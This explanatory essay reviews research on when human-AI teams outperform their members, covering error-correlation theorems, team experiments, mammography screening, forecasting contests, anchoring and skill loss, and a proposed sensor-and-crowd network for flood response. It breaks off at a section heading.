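Each member's confidence is the obvious guide to a particular case. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), complementarity between people and language models requires that they make different errors and that they are right more often when they are more confident. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) develop algorithms for a common situation in which the model gives a probability for every possible label and the person names only one. They prove that the accuracy of their combination depends on more than the accuracy of each member.

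### A second person or a second machine

Beating the best member may be too easy a test, because a pair of people or a pair of machines might also pass it. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a mixed pair as complementary only if it beats both of those pairs.

In their model, each member has a hidden score for every possible label. The correct label tends to score higher, but noise can hide this, and the noise in two members' scores may be correlated. Let a_H and a_M be how far the correct label stands out from the noise for the person and the machine, and let ρ be the correlation. Steyvers and colleagues prove that a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity whose square is

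(a_H² + a_M² − 2·ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

This is the averaging formula in another form, since replacing a_H with 1/s_H and a_M with 1/s_M gives one divided by the lowest variance. The earlier ceiling also applies, so a higher correlation hurts the mixed pair only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker member's ability to the stronger's.

In a test of the model, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images. The correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people, and 0.71 between two machines. So a mixed pair has a clear advantage when its members are about equally good, but the advantage disappears if one is much better. With these correlations, the formula predicts that a mixed pair will beat two machines only if the person's ability is at least about 72 per cent of the machine's.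 If the noise in people and machines were entirely uncorrelated, the threshold would still be about 41 per cent.

On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs were right 63.6 per cent of the time when the model combining their answers used only their labels. Accuracy rose to 74.8 per cent when the model also used both members' confidence and corrected for the mistakes each tended to make with particular labels.

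The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, interchangeable people and interchangeable machines. It also assumes that a statistical model combines the answers, and Steyvers and colleagues fitted theirs to images with known correct labels. The theorem doesn't cover a person who sees a machine's answer and then decides for herself, and she may do much worse. The networks date from the mid-2010s or earlier, so the measured correlations may not hold for current systems.

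### Different kinds of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, consider a person who is better than the machine at some types of case and worse at others. They give both the person and the machine an average loss, a measure of error, on each type. They assume that the team's loss on a type depends only on its two members' losses on that type and lies between them. The team's loss is then a weighted average of the two, and the person's weight can vary from type to type.

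Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if one side is at least as good as the other on every type, if each side's loss is constant across types, or if the weight on the person never varies.

Their main example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease with help from an algorithm. Two types of medical record are equally common. The doctor's loss is 1.15 on one type and 0.35 on the other, for an average of 0.75. The algorithm's losses are 0.2 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If the doctor gets a weight of 0.25 on the type she finds hard and 0.75 on the type she finds easy, the team's average loss is 0.45, which beats the algorithm. If the doctor's losses are instead 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, their individual averages and the weights stay the same, but the team's average loss rises to 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

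The exact condition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Call the person's average loss H and the algorithm's A, with A the smaller. The team beats the algorithm if

(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < the covariance between that weight and the algorithm's loss minus the person's

In the successful example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is how much the team improves on the algorithm. The team must therefore rely on the person most where the algorithm does worst relative to her, and the gain has to outweigh the extra loss from using someone who is worse on average. The team can still beat the algorithm when both members do worse on the same type. Donahue and colleagues give an example of this with the same team loss of 0.45.

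Donahue and colleagues prove that with complementarity of this kind, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the person alone. In the successful example with the doctor, the loss on the type she finds easy rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This could be serious if the types correspond to different groups of patients.

In the river forecast, a constant weight of 0.2 on the person beats the machine alone. This is consistent with the theorem about weights because the forecast breaks the second assumption. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the combined forecast has a variance of 0.8, compared with 4 for the person and 1 for the machine. The assumption suits teams that choose one member's answer, but it is too pessimistic for numerical estimates. Whether the theorem about one side being better everywhere applies also depends on how finely someone divides the cases. A machine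 may beat doctors in every hospital department and still be wrong about individual patients whom a doctor would diagnose correctly, but those patients are hard to recognise in advance.

### No rule is safe everywhere

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining members who know their own reliability well does not guarantee an improvement. They consider yes-or-no questions and members who are calibrated, which means that when a member gives a probability of 80 per cent, the answer is yes 80 per cent of the time. A fixed rule turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule never does worse than the *least* accurate member, in any possible situation, then it must always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

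A small example, built from the construction in their proof, shows how sensible rules go wrong. A person and a machine estimate the chance that each of 34 patients is ill:

| Patients | Truth | Person's estimate | Machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% |

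The person and the machine are both calibrated. The person gives 5 patients a 40 per cent chance of being ill, and 2 of them are ill; she gives 15 patients an 80 per cent chance, and 12 of them are ill. Working alone, the person and the machine each misdiagnose 5 of the 34 patients. A team that follows whichever member is more confident misdiagnoses 6, because it calls all the healthy patients ill. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same 6 mistakes.

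If the team in the example had kept records, it would notice that a combination of 40 and 80 per cent always meant a healthy patient, and it would make no mistakes. This requires data on how the members' answers, taken together, relate to the truth. Machine-learning methods that teach a system when to defer to a person use this kind of data.

A combination can also beat its best member when the members' errors are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine will err independently. Another approach is to put one member in charge and let the other overrule a decision only when certain that it is wrong. Even 95 per cent confidence is not enough to guarantee a gain, because a member who is right 95 per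 cent of the time overall may be right much less often when the two disagree.

The theorem assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the worst member. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a rule that fails somewhere may still work well in most hospitals. It does not cover members who explain their reasons to each other, since the rule uses only their probabilities. Peng and colleagues nevertheless think it helps explain why most experiments have failed to find complementarity.

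### How correlated the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different AI models tend to make the same errors. If their errors were independent, a team could get its second opinion from another model and would have little need for a person. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers.

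*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The weaker models in the vote may account for some of the shortfall, but a majority vote of 15 models that erred independently and were each right 75 per cent of the time would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Shared errors are also harder for a model to reject. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, among outside sources with the same error rate, the worst for a language model is one that makes the mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

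People seem to offer a more independent second opinion than another model does. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared committees of three paid raters with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between a committee and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. Byun and Wilder also found that people's errors were positively correlated with language models' errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

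Shi and colleagues' figures offer a real case to compare with the yes-or-no example. Over 3,957 questions, the committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of questions only the committee was right, and on 15.5 per cent only Sonnet was. When only one was right, a team would need to choose correctly just over 55 per cent of the time to beat Sonnet. Perfect choices would bring its accuracy to 78.0 per cent. The 55 per cent threshold is much easier to reach than the example's 69 per cent, partly because Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which models already did well.

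Researchers tested 260 set-ups for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, the combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The models' confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. When Sonnet gave one right answer and one wrong one, it stated more confidence in the right one only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

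Letting the raters see a model's suggestions did not solve the problem either. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, though the drop fits what happens among people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that pooling independent judgements improves accuracy, while people who see each other's answers converge and make larger errors as a group. A team can protect the person's independence by recording her answer before she sees the machine's, but it still needs a way to tell which answer is right.

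## How human-AI teams have performed in tests

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person sees the AI's answer and then gives the final one. Researchers have run several hundred experiments on people working with AI since 2020. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than their best member alone.

### The average team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the conditions. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because one experiment can test several set-ups.

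Effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. The teams did worse than whichever member was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average they achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

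Teams outperformed both people and AI working alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, teams of this kind will lose their advantage once AI outperforms people.

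The kind of task also mattered. On decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, the teams did worse than their best member alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = 0.19). The estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The suggested explanation is that creating something mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so a person and a machine can each do part of it. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between their answers.

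These results mostly concern AI from before the spread of language models, and there was some reason to expect newer systems to do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Generative AI is also designed for creation tasks, where the early signs were good.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments shrinks this shortfall to −0.20. The agents may have misread some papers, though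 an auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in a sample of 30.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone, so in the other 397 there is no way to tell whether the person contributed anything. Teams outperformed people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the person was. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people passing on the AI's better answers. The gain over people may also be overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

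Giving the person and the AI different parts of the work looks promising. Teams that did this performed better than other teams relative to both people alone and the better member. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show anything. The new evidence is stronger but still exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

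### Breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a division of labour between radiologists and software on real patients. It randomly assigned women in the national screening programme either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with the help of software called Transpara. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could also use the software's findings to help them interpret the mammograms.

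*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

The later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and false positives did not rise significantly.

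Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the increase, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are a more direct test, since they are found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. The trial's final results showed 12 per cent fewer of these with the software. This reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse than the old one. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, by 6.7 per cent, while specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

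MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with software can do better than radiologists alone, with much less work. It cannot show complementarity, because it had no group of women whose mammograms the software read alone.

Other evidence suggests that the software and the radiologists do miss different cancers. On Norwegian mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which are found between screenings in women whom radiologists had cleared. A high score is only a warning, since healthy women can get one too. A newer version agreed more with radiologists, giving its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers they found, up from 87.1, but it did no better on interval cancers.

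### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answers, and events eventually settle who was right. Until recently, people were clearly better at it than AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots were worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a score of −11.3 for the third quarter of 2024, followed by −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, so the bots were, if anything, falling further behind.

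In the first months of 2026, the bot team's score against a team of ten human professionals jumped to −1.25 over 99 questions. The confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. The professionals were still ahead as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot. As a team, they outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

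In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time.

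In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. The objection is fair, although the company has an obvious interest in the matter.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people took third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner in under 150 hours, and it also beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants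 were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup's questions extend only four months ahead. Even so, after this result it was no longer safe to assume that a good human forecaster would beat a good bot on questions of this kind.

People may keep an advantage on conditional forecasts, which matter most for policy. A conditional forecast estimates what would follow if a given event happened, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts believed it was still behind the top superforecasters. Michelucci's network would need conditional forecasts because its users are supposed to try out solutions before applying them.

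All these contests set people against machines, but many of the human forecasters already use AI for research, according to both Hindustan Times and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Some of the human entrants that the bots beat in September were therefore presumably human-AI teams.

Evidence on deliberately combining human and AI judgment is mixed. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models which project in each pair would raise more. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the best human forecaster roughly 60 per cent. Combined human and AI forecasts were no more accurate than the best model's.

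This is to be expected, because if the human and the model made independent errors, a team with those two accuracies would have to pick the right side in about 71 per cent of its disagreements just to match the model.

Combinations did better where people and machines were closer in ability. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which traders bet on whether other scientists could repeat a published result. Markets with both human and AI traders had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while purely human markets did best in psychology. Some fields had very few results to bet on, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with more data. In one field, the AI markets and the mixed markets each got three out of five right.

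The clearest case of complementarity comes from averaging forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, which already reflected the judgments of many people and, increasingly, trading bots. Combining the system's forecasts with those prices still produced more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, without anyone having to decide case by case which to trust.

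### Relying on the machine too much or too little

A person who makes the final decision can over-rely on the machine, accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting its answer when it is right. An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper shows both errors. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews after being shown an AI's verdict and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent.

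A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a wrong verdict makes it right and overruling a right verdict makes it wrong. In every 100 reviews, people must have overruled four more of the AI's right verdicts than its wrong ones. If, for illustration, they overruled 10 of its 73 right verdicts and 6 of its 27 wrong ones, the team would score 69. The 10 right verdicts they overruled are under-reliance, and the 21 wrong verdicts they accepted are over-reliance. Simply telling people to trust the AI more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. In this example it would raise the score, but never above 73.

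The same researchers also had people identify birds, using the same screen layout and pool of participants. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. If errors were independent in both tasks, people chose correctly in about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI over birds but only about 60 per cent of those over hotel reviews, where always siding with the AI would have been right 69 per cent of the time. People seem to be bad at telling when an AI is wrong about a subject they know little about.

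Researchers have often tried to improve team performance by showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, teams that received explanations outperformed people alone by a wider margin than teams that didn't. This may only mean that explanations persuade people to accept answers from an AI that is better at the task than they are.

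Telling people how their decisions turned out may work better. A participant who never finds out whether the review was fake cannot learn which kinds of review the machine misjudges. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies had overlooked such feedback. Studies that gave it showed somewhat more complementarity, although the evidence is tentative. Outside the laboratory, feedback is much harder to give on a climate policy than on a forecast of next month's oil price.

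Over-reliance may also do less harm than people fear. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why, but the assistant's information may have been useful regardless of its tone.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Unlike someone who over-relies on a machine, an anchored person may think hard about the question and still not move far enough from that answer. Anchoring is especially damaging to a team because it makes the members' errors more correlated. It may explain why the raters in Shi and colleagues' safety experiment did worse on the cases Claude got wrong when they saw its suggestions.

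The obvious remedy is to hide the machine's answer at first, as the Swedish mammography study ScreenTrustCAD did. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software acted as a third reader. If the software gave a case a high enough risk score, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither of the first two had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

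Having radiologists read independently of the software takes more work, though. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram, while MASAI used the software to decide which mammograms needed two readers and so cut the reading by 44 per cent. Radiologists in MASAI could see the software's findings and still caught more cancers than those who worked without it. The trial cannot show how much those findings anchored their judgement, or whether they would have caught even more by reading each mammogram before checking the software.

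AI models also anchor on human forecasts. Good Judgment cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which the AI did no better or worse than the market. The AI's explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the AI's estimate dipped below 90. The Fed did cut rates, though one correct forecast proves little. A model that repeats the market price adds no information to it, even if its forecasts score well on a leaderboard.

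### Loss of skill

A person who hands part of her job to a machine practises that part less and may get worse at it. She then becomes less able to spot the machine's mistakes, even though spotting them was often the reason for keeping her in the team. Because the machine's answers keep the team's score up, her decline can go unnoticed for a long time, until the machine fails or someone takes it away.

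An experiment that only measures how people perform with the machine cannot detect whether using it weakens their own skills. To detect that, researchers have to take the machine away afterwards and compare people who had used it with people who had not. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in *AutoAnalysis* that their averages do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. They cite research by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics, which found that generative AI "without guardrails" can harm learning. A pupil failing to acquire a skill is different from an expert losing one, but either leaves the team with a weaker human member.

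Breast screening shows why loss of skill is hard to avoid when software takes over part of a job. The MASAI method cuts radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, which is one of its main attractions but also reduces their practice by the same amount. The images they still read include a larger share of suspicious ones, which might preserve their skills or might make them worse at recognising what is normal. A screening programme could find out by regularly giving radiologists a set of old mammograms to read without the software.

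### Unfair comparisons

Some of these tests favour the machine by preventing people from gathering their own information. Csaszar and colleagues gave people and models the same written project descriptions, and the three investors had to work without any technology. This is a fair way to compare reasoning, but real investors can phone the founder or try the product.

Many experiments also use participants who have little reason to be good at the task. In the 2026 analysis, people hired through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. The standard is also slightly too high, because it compares a team with whichever member scored higher, and the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been lucky. This effect should be small when one member is far ahead, but it matters when the two are close, which is also when a team has the best chance of beating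 them both.

A single accuracy score can hide what people contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as cases where rare mistakes are extremely harmful. A team that is slightly less accurate than the machine overall may still be preferable if the person catches the worst errors. To test this, researchers would have to weight errors by the harm they cause, which most of the experiments did not do.

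Other comparisons favour people, mainly because the AI systems tested are out of date. The 2024 analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it also lags behind the technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat every manager and investor at judging Kickstarter projects, was no longer one of the strongest models when the draft appeared in February 2026. A newer model would probably have widened the gap and made it even harder for a person to help.

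The most important omission is any task that a person and a machine cannot each attempt alone. Experiments cannot measure complementarity on such tasks, and the 2024 analysis excluded them, which rules out human computation in Michelucci and Dickinson's sense. Hundreds of experiments therefore show how a person does when a machine offers a complete answer to the same question, but they provide little evidence about jobs that need both from the start.

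## How a network of people, machines and sensors would work

Michelucci and Dickinson's network would act on an answer, measure what happened, and use the measurement in the next round, whereas most experiments on human-AI teams end when someone gives an answer. It would be a cyber-physical network, in which computers use sensors to measure the physical world and actuators (devices such as motors, valves and switches) to change it. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, surveys groups of connected devices of this kind and treats people as optional members, but a hybrid network would require them. Nobody has built the whole system, but most of its parts exist separately.

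Flood forecasting is one example of how such a network could work. *A U.S. Research Roadmap for Human Computation* (Michelucci, Shanley and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned game called UpRiver, which the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre was developing with partners and which might suit the Mono River basin in Togo. Villagers would text in the river's current level and their guess of its level at a later time, such as 48 hours ahead. The closest guess would win a point, and the top scorer in each community would exchange the points for a prize at the end of the rainy season. Once a computer model of the river was good enough, it would join the game as a player called Mike.

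UpRiver covers only the start of the cycle. The table adds what a complete network would do about the same flood.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | The height of the river | Readings with a time and place | Gauges, satellites, people with phones |
| Update the model | New readings and the last forecast | An estimate of the flood now and a new forecast | River forecasts several days ahead |
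| Split the work | Gaps in the model | Tasks for people and software | Crowdsourcing platforms |
| Contribute | Tasks | Separate answers, often conflicting | Volunteers, paid workers, AI models |
| Merge | Conflicting answers | One answer and a level of confidence | Statistical algorithms |
| Try out options | Possible plans | A forecast for each plan | Good models of water, poor models of people |
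| Act | The chosen plan | Opened gates, warnings, evacuations | Automatic controls, emergency services |
| Sense again | The river and villages after the action | The error in the forecast | The same sensors as before |

### Sensing and updating

Sensing can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with computing. Floods carry gauges away, and a village that has lost its phone mast can't send readings when they matter most. UpRiver also has a conflict of interest, because the villagers who report the river level can win prizes for guessing it correctly, so someone who guessed 2.8 metres has a reason to report 2.8 metres whatever the gauge shows. The obvious check is to compare each reading with a second person's, or with readings from the next villages along the river.

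The network then has to combine a new reading with its model's prediction, and it can use the same averaging formula as for two forecasters. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 metres and its errors have a spread of 0.4, while a villager reports 3.6 metres and such readings have a spread of 0.2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reading gets a weight of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. The new estimate is 3.48 metres, with a spread of about 0.18. Weather services update their forecasts in much the same way, with millions of observations at a time. The method fails when somebody misjudges the spreads. If a broken gauge is assumed to be accurate, its readings get too much weight and make the whole model less accurate.

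River forecasting has improved a lot since 2015. By late 2024 Google's flood-forecasting service covered more than 100 countries and looked up to seven days ahead. But people also have to believe a forecast, and UpRiver has a clever way to address this. Players send in their own guess first and receive Mike's a minute after the deadline, so they cannot anchor on it. They then see how high the river rose. Over a season they would learn how often Mike's guess is closer than theirs, a kind of feedback that most experiments on human-AI teams left out.

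### Splitting the work

Suppose the forecast is bad and the network has to find which roads are still open. Software can cut a satellite photograph into 1,000 squares and send them to people, who mark the flooded roads in each. These microtasks are easy to organise because nobody needs to know what anyone else is doing. If three people check each square, each check takes 30 seconds, and 100 people are online, the job takes 15 minutes. With 1,000 people it would take a minute and a half.

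An evacuation plan does not divide up like this, because the best route for one village depends on which roads the others are using. It needs an iterative workflow, in which each person's output goes to the next. Someone drafts a set of routes. Software works out how long each would take and finds that one bridge will be under water by noon. A bus driver who knows the area suggests a farm track instead, and the next person reassigns the buses accordingly. Wikipedia articles grow in roughly this way.

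Iteration is slower, since ten revisions of 20 minutes each take more than three hours however many people are available. The people revising a draft also don't judge independently, because they all start from the same first idea and may never question it. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", which pools independent judgements, from collective intelligence, which comes from people interacting and adapting to each other. A network could combine the two by collecting several independent drafts and then having people revise the best one, but this takes more people, and somebody has to decide which draft is best.

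### Merging the answers

Suppose three volunteers, Ann, Ben and Cal, each look at the same 20 photographs and say whether the road is flooded. All three agree on 10 photographs. Ben disagrees with the other two on 4, Cal on another 4, and Ann on the last 2. Nobody knows the right answers. A majority vote would overrule Ann on those 2.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more careful method in 1979. Their algorithm estimates the answers and each contributor's reliability together, by going back and forth between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps as formulas. In the first step, the probability that the true answer is *k* is proportional to

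(share of photographs for which *k* is true) × (chance that Ann gives her answer when *k* is true) × (the same chance for Ben) × (the same chance for Cal)

In the second step, the algorithm recalculates those chances by counting how often each person gave each answer, weighting each photograph by the probabilities from the first step. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Judged by the majority vote, Ann is right on 18 of 20 photographs, or 90 per cent, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Ben and Cal are each right on 16, or 80 per cent, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If flooded and dry roads are equally common and each person is equally accurate on both, the odds that Ann is right when she disagrees with both of the others are 9 to 4 × 4, or 9 to 16, which is a probability of 36 per cent.

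So the majority is only probably right about those two photographs, and Ben and Cal should no longer get full credit for them. Their estimated accuracy falls to 76 per cent, while Ann's hardly changes, at 89 per cent. The probability that Ann's answer is right now rises to 45 per cent. It passes 50 per cent in the fourth round, so the algorithm overrules the majority, and it eventually settles at 72 per cent. By then Ann's estimated accuracy is 95 per cent and that of the other two is 72 per cent.

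It can do this without an answer key because Ann agrees with each of the others on 14 photographs, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 12. With so few photographs, the difference could easily be luck, but real projects have thousands. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that answers from three informative contributors are enough for this kind of estimate if their errors are independent given the true answer.

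*Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) acknowledges that the independence assumption is rarely true in practice, though methods that make it often work well anyway. The assumption could fail badly in a network that includes AI, because AI models tend to share errors. If Ben and Cal were two bots built on the same model and always gave the same answer, the algorithm would conclude that neither of them ever makes a mistake. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the method to AI contributors but keeps the assumption.

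It may not be clear which of a network's contributors are people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis of online survey responses from 13 companies. Fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that was probably not human, compared with around 16 per cent of 400 responses from the thirteenth. The survey company Prolific built the detection tool and paid for the research. Such tools will miss some machine-written text.

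### EyeWire and YardMap

In 2016, Michelucci and his institute pointed to several working projects, including EyeWire, a game for mapping the neurons of the retina. The Science Explorer's *Human-Machine Superintelligence Key to Solving “Wicked” Global Problems* reports that 165,000 volunteers had worked on it. EyeWire shows a player a small cube of tissue with part of a neuron coloured in. Software has already guessed which pieces belong together, and the player adds missing pieces and leaves out wrong ones. Several players trace each cube, so the game combines microtasks with merging.

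EyeWire succeeded, and AI did more of the work in its successor, FlyWire. AI made a first draft of the tracing of a fruit fly's whole brain, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The map, published in October 2024, contains 139,255 neurons. People were still needed, but each correction covered far more tissue than an EyeWire player had traced by hand.

YardMap came closer to the network Michelucci wanted because its participants built on each other's work. Cornell launched it in 2012 to map how people manage their gardens and other land for wildlife. It later became the Habitat Network, a joint project with the conservation charity The Nature Conservancy, and its mapping tool appears to have closed around the end of the decade. Its maps of hedges and bird feeders are evidence that people took part, but not that birds benefited. Testing that would have required counting birds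 on mapped and unmapped land over several years, which is the "sense again" step of the cycle.

### Stall Catchers

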